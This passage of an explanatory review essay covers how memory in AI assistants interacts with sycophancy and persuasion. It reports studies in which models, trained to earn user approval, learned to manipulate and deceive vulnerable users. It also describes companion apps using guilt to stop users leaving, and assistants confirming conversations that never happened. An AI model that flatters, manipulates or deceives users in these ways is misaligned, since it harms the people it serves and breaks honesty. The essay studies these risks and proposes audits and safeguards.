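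Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for causes in training. They found limited support in three large collections of human ratings for the common explanation that people reward models for flattery. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one only slightly more often than the reverse, and many of those cases involved claims that deserved agreement. Automated judges were a clearer risk. When the researchers asked a model to write marking criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded answers that "validate their views". They then trained a small model with criteria that emphasised one of 20 such values, or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise the value agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than those trained on the opposite. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, so typical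 training may do less harm.

### Beliefs that stay in memory

A stored belief can influence an answer even when the user's new message contains no opinion. Pulipaka and colleagues put false or extreme views into models' memories and then asked neutral questions. They describe models that repeated the user's belief, flattered something the user identified with, or deferred to the user's claimed expertise.

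*OP-Bench* (2026) adds a mistake that only an assistant with memory can make, which is to confirm a memory it doesn't have. If the woman writes, "You told me last month that I wasn't ready to manage people," the assistant may agree even though no such conversation took place.

Repeated objections during a conversation can also lead a model to concede. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), models received ten rounds of objections and conceded more often as the rounds went on. Ordinary personalization did not significantly increase how often they conceded, but objections that drew heavily on the user's own experience did.

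Agreement becomes a more serious problem if the assistant saves it to memory. Suppose it agrees that the woman isn't suited to management and records this as a fact about her. A year later, it may recommend against a promotion because of its own earlier sycophancy. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) recommends testing filters on what an assistant writes to its memory and measuring how much useful personalization remains.

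### Whether personal details make arguments more persuasive

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

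When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than in debates between two people without them. This means that, whenever the two opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 64.4 per cent

of the time. Human opponents did not become significantly more persuasive when they had the same details.

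That result compares GPT-4 with people, but measuring the value of the personal details requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original paper also reported a significant difference for that comparison, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, attributed to a calculation error. The corrected difference in odds is 48.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4 with the details would beat GPT-4 without them about 60 per cent of the time, but the data are consistent with anything from 49 to 69 per cent.

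A far larger study found that personalization had only a small effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 models tried to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The experiments tested three ways of using personal information: giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, training models on conversations that included these details and demographic facts, and using a second model with the same information to choose the most persuasive reply. On average, personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 points on a 100-point agreement scale, and no method added more than 1 point.

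| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

These effects can last. In one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the change in opinion remained a month later.

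Telling a model to use facts also made it less accurate. With that instruction, 62 per cent of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation on average, far more than most people would check. An assistant could therefore mislead the woman about her job offer by giving her many apparent reasons, even if it used nothing it remembered about her.

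### Reconciling the two studies

After the correction, the studies hardly conflict. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from their size. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups of n people, a study needs that difference to be at least about

d = 2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Suppose σ is 20 points on a 100-point scale. With 150 people in each group, the number who debated GPT-4 with and without personal details, a study could reliably detect only a difference of about 6.5 points. Detecting a difference of 0.43 points would take roughly 34,000 people in each group. The value of σ is invented and Salvi and colleagues used a five-point scale, but the comparison shows why their study could neither confirm nor rule out an effect as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

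The format may matter too. In the debates, GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the argument that suited the listener could have made a difference. Hackenburg's models talked for seven turns on average and could present so many arguments that some would suit almost anyone. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Both studies also used fairly shallow personal information. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring a message to someone's demographics shouldn't help if the person doesn't much care about those traits. Tailoring it to personality or moral values might work better. A recorded fear of failure is closer to that kind of information than age or employment status is.

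Poor comparison groups explain some other positive results. Yazan and colleagues describe a series of political experiments in which personalization first appeared to be the most effective strategy. When the researchers added a group that received non-personalized messages, the difference was no longer significant.

One experiment presented 407 British participants with a fictional flood-protection project and a budget recommended by experts. An assistant then argued against the experts. With some people it related its arguments to their job, studies or hobbies, with some it used praise and emojis, with some it did both, and with the rest it did neither. Tailoring alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, and so did warmth alone. Using both made it about as persuasive as using neither. In every group, more than half of the people who had first approved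 the budget rejected it after the chat. In the tailored answers, the assistant told people it was drawing on their background, which may have made them suspicious. Those answers were also longer. People might react differently to tailoring they don't notice.

Other results are also mixed. PsyPost (2026) describes political experiments in which personalized messages moved opinions no more than a single generic message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalized appeals raised more donations than generic ones in one of its two studies. In both studies, appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worse. An assistant that misjudges a user may therefore become less persuasive.

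### Months of real memory

Neither Salvi nor Hackenburg tested an assistant that had talked with the same person for months. Such an assistant could remember which arguments had persuaded that person, as well as the person's traits.

Researchers have begun to build systems of this kind. *MERIT* (2026) describes a program for persuading the same person in conversations over several years. The program records which strategies it tried, how they turned out and what the person conceded. If the woman once changed her mind about a course after hearing that a friend had taken it, a system like this could mention friends again when she asks about the job. The studies of demographic details tell us little about how well that would work.

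The longest trials of memory have mostly measured how people feel about a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, with memory on for some and off for others. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), memory did not affect how appealing people found the chatbot or their social and emotional health, but it made them more likely to see it as a friend rather than a tool.

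Akbulut and colleagues ran a shorter trial at Google DeepMind. For five days, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The chatbot read summaries of the earlier days for one group, read a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and had no personal information for the third. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and memory did not significantly affect this. People whose chatbot had memory did not accept more of its impossible suggestions, but in an exploratory analysis they accepted more of its plausible ones.

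The number of personal details people shared also rose faster when the assistant had memory, although they did not report more intimate conversations. This is some evidence from human users for the disclosure loop that Kaneko and colleagues found mainly in simulations.

These results count against the fear that memory quickly gives an assistant power over its users. But five conversations are few compared with the years of use companies hope for, and the DeepMind chatbot had instructions not to speculate about traits people hadn't stated.

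### Learning whom to manipulate

A model can learn to manipulate users even if the company training it never planned for that. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models to get positive feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users who would reward it. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

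This is a fairly old experiment with simulated users, and it doesn't establish that any commercial assistant behaves this way. Later work makes the underlying problem more credible. The training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that a badly chosen reward can make a model more agreeable even if nobody asks for flattery. They also cite OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, which shows that such problems can reach a product before its maker corrects them.

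Memory could make targeting easier. Instead of having to recognise a vulnerable person from the current conversation, a model with memory might receive the sentence "User fears failure" before she types anything. Williams and Carroll did not test this, but their result is a strong reason for companies not to reward a model for keeping users happy while also giving it a list of those users' weaknesses.

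For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had a GPT model play a user on six companion apps, including Character.ai and Talkie. The simulated user said goodbye after the companion's fourth reply, and the researchers collected 200 responses to that goodbye from each app. They identified six manipulative tactics, which included implying that leaving would hurt the companion, pressing the user to answer a question, and ignoring the goodbye.

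Guilt about abandoning a program gives a person no reason to stay, so appealing to that guilt fits the definition of manipulation well. Asking a question at the end of a chat is less clearly manipulative, since friends also ask questions when someone is leaving. These tactics appeared after only a few messages, so they don't depend on a long memory. A companion that remembered a user's loneliness could use them more effectively, but the experiment didn't measure that.

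### When personal context helps

Memory can also prevent harm. Suppose a user asks which bridges in a city are open to pedestrians at night. Nearly everyone who asks this is planning a walk. If 1 per cent are in crisis, and people in crisis are ten times as likely as the others to have recently told the assistant that they felt hopeless, then that memory raises the probability of a crisis to

(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99) = 9 per cent

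The numbers are invented. At 9 per cent, the assistant should ask how the person is before it lists bridges, but it should not treat them as suicidal. An assistant without memory would have no reason to ask.

Little direct evidence shows that current assistants do this well. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes remembering a person's history from responding appropriately as their needs change. It notes that general-purpose assistants can collect sensitive information about people's mental health even though nobody designed or tested them for long-term support. It also cites research in which extra context led models to interpret people's emotions in demographically biased ways. Remembering a user's depression could help an assistant notice danger, but it could also lead the assistant to treat every bad day as a symptom.

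There is better evidence that memory makes assistants more helpful in everyday use, including the higher helpfulness ratings in Kaneko's experiment. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) points out that forgetting can also be harmful, since an assistant serving someone with mild cognitive impairment could make serious mistakes if it loses information the person relies on it to keep. Turning memory off for everyone would therefore be a poor response to sycophancy.

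### Showing users what memory changed

Jain and colleagues suggest displaying a user's memory profile at the top of the chat, marking which details influenced each answer, and letting the user control how much the assistant personalizes. Akbulut and colleagues want people to be able to find and remove what they have shared. These sensible proposals address the part of manipulation that depends on hiding information from the user.

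They are weaker against sycophancy. The woman may read in her profile that she fears failure and agree, but she still won't know that the assistant would have encouraged her to take the job if it hadn't stored that sentence. The display can also be wrong. *Causal Memory Policy* describes memories that remain visible to the user but no longer affect the answers. It proposes withholding memories at random to learn which ones help.

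A button that shows the answer without memory would be more informative than a list of memory entries. If a user asks whether to accept a job and both answers recommend it, with only the wording different, the assistant has adapted its wording to her. If the recommendation changes, she can ask why. Generating a second answer costs money, but the company could offer it only for advice on subjects such as work, health and personal finance.

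### Keeping memory out of factual answers

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that assistants leave out a user's profile, or summarize it differently, when a task calls for correcting the user. The user's politics, for example, have no bearing on whether a vaccine causes a disease. Leaving the profile out removes its effect completely, which no instruction to ignore it can guarantee.

Developers can also change the instructions that come with memories. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives examples of a mild and an aggressive style. The mild one tells the model to use clearly relevant memories and lets it personalize the examples in a factual answer, but not the core answer. The aggressive one tells it always to look for connections to what it knows about the user, even for factual questions. The mild style is closer to what a careful adviser would do, though the excess agreement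 in Jain's study may have come partly from an instruction to personalize.

Many questions can't be sorted so neatly. The right dose of a medicine is a factual matter, but the answer may depend on a kidney disease recorded in the user's profile. The woman's question combines facts about the job with her own values. A workable rule is that memory may change which facts are relevant to the user but not whether a claim is true. An assistant could draft its answer without the profile, add personal details, and check whether its conclusion has changed. Jain and colleagues similarly suggest that models could detect sycophancy by comparing their answers with ones generated without context. A change would be acceptable if the assistant could justify it with something like the kidney disease, but not if its reason were that the woman seems to want to hear no.

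### Audits with matched users

An auditor can create pairs of accounts that are identical except for one memory, and so find differences that no single user could see. For example, both accounts would ask about the same job offer, but only one account's memory would mention a fear of failure. The auditor would repeat this many times, because a model's answers vary even when the memories are the same. Bhattacharjee's comparison of the same message with and without a profile is a version of this test.

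A good adviser would also speak differently to an anxious person, so a difference alone doesn't prove wrongdoing. The auditor would need to check whether the recommendation changed, whether the reasons were true, and who benefited. If the anxious account gets more suggestions to buy coaching or keep chatting, the company should explain why.

Auditors would also have to choose which memories to test. If a model mistreats only 2 per cent of users, an auditor who samples 50 users at random has a 36 per cent chance of including none of the mistreated users (0.98⁵⁰). Deliberately testing memories of loneliness, debt, illness and fear would work much better than random sampling. Since developers outside the companies can't test the real memory features directly, auditors would need the companies' cooperation or many realistic accounts built up over time.

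### Legal bans

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI since February 2025. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Another ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

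Fear of failure isn't on that list, so the woman would probably have to base a complaint on the first ban. A deliberately false warning that made her accept a ruinous job might violate it. A companion that uses guilt to keep someone talking for another ten minutes probably wouldn't, unless the harm built up over time. Most sycophancy would also fall outside the bans, because an assistant that agrees too readily usually isn't deceiving anyone on purpose.

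The law requires significant harm, so it does not treat every emotional advertisement or pep talk as an offence, but it also largely does not cover small, repeated influence. The woman would also have to prove that the assistant changed her decision, which is difficult because she saw only one version of its advice. A regulator could prove this more easily if companies had to keep a short-lived record of which memories went into an answer and let auditors run the same question without them.
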